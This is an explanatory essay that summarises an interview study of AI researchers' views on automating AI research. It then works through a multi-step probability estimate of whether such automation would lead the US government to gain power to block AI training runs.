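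Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

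A researcher can call a risk severe without expecting it to happen. Sixteen of the researchers interviewed expressed doubt about explosive growth, so at least 11 of those who named the risk also expressed this doubt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Field (2026) writes in his own summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected continued scaling to produce AI that matched human researchers.

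People at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough, for example in creativity or in telling good ideas from bad ones. Interviewees suggested that people who expect automated research are more likely to join the companies, where they see new models before anyone else. They also said that companies want to impress investors, while academics gain respect by finding faults. One PhD student said that a researcher who raised these ideas at a university risked looking like a crackpot.

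The interviews help explain why people disagree, but they cannot show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those with strong views may have been more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field alone grouped the answers into themes, with an AI system's help for some questions, so nobody checked whether a second person would have grouped them the same way. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 evidence on automation.

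### The odds of government control

Government intervention came up in seven of Field and colleagues' interviews as a reason companies might not be able to keep an automated researcher to themselves. One company researcher said the US government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them". Others expected reporting, testing and access for officials to increase gradually. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines (thresholds that would trigger a major response), but almost all favoured more transparency.

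None of this gives a probability of government control, and the forecasts of superhuman researchers and superintelligence cover only technology. To estimate the last step, forecasters would need to answer a conditional question such as "If AI systems do all AI research at one company by the end of 2028, will the US government gain the power to block training runs within a year?"

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have been slow to offer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a market has to refund every bet if the condition is not met, and that such questions attract fewer customers. AI forecasting systems could answer conditional questions cheaply, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested some about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones.

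Even a good answer would not show that automation caused the government to act, because a serious cyberattack might lead to new government powers whether or not AI research was automated. Forecasters should therefore also answer the question assuming no automation. The difference between the two answers would roughly show how much automation matters.

The question also has to specify a level of control. California and New York already require some reporting, so if the question asked about "any binding power", the answer would be yes before the research is automated. Government ownership must be less likely than "permission or anything stronger", because that category includes ownership.

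### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a confident reader and a doubtful reader each estimate the chance that full automation by the end of 2028 leads the US government to take the power to block training or internal use. They give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Their figures for the first two steps roughly follow Kokotajlo and Erdil, and the figures for the government's response are invented. The confident reader gives a 56% chance that both of the first two steps happen, and the doubtful reader gives 15%.

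| Step | Confident reader | Doubtful reader | Confident reader's result after adopting the doubtful figure | Doubtful reader's result after adopting the confident figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2028 | 75% | 30% | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| Progress speeds up enough for one year to matter | 75% | 50% | 27.0% | 2.7% |
| The government finds out in time | 90% | 60% | 27.0% | 2.7% |
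| It takes the power to block training or internal use | 80% | 20% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| All four | 40.5% | 1.8% | | |

The last step, the government's response, changes the result most for both readers. Its figures are invented, so this does not prove that government is the largest uncertainty. But the readers' disagreement about the technology changes the result by a factor of 3.75, and a disagreement about whether the government's response has a probability of 20% or 80% changes it by a factor of four. Someone who has studied the growth models closely but only guessed at the politics could therefore be very far off.

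If the last step required ownership, the confident reader might lower its probability from 80% to 10%, and the doubtful reader from 20% to 1%. Their overall probabilities would fall to about 5% and 0.1%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is advancing fast enough to give each of four steps a 90% probability, and that otherwise each has a 30% probability. The chance that all four happen is then 33%, the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴. Multiplying the average probability of each step, 60%, gives only 13%, because it leaves out the tendency of the steps to succeed or fail together.

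Some connections reduce the probability instead. Faster acceleration would give officials more reason to act but less time to notice and pass a law. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment and governance are good enough to detect when development starts to go wrong, which is a reason to lower the figure for the third step. Early government action could also prevent the first step. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so someone who expects Congress to pass a speed limit soon should give automation a lower probability than they do.

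Government control could also have other causes. If the doubtful reader sees a 40% chance that cyberattacks or a dispute over military use will lead to the same power by the end of 2029, the total probability is close to 42%, of which automated research contributes less than two points.
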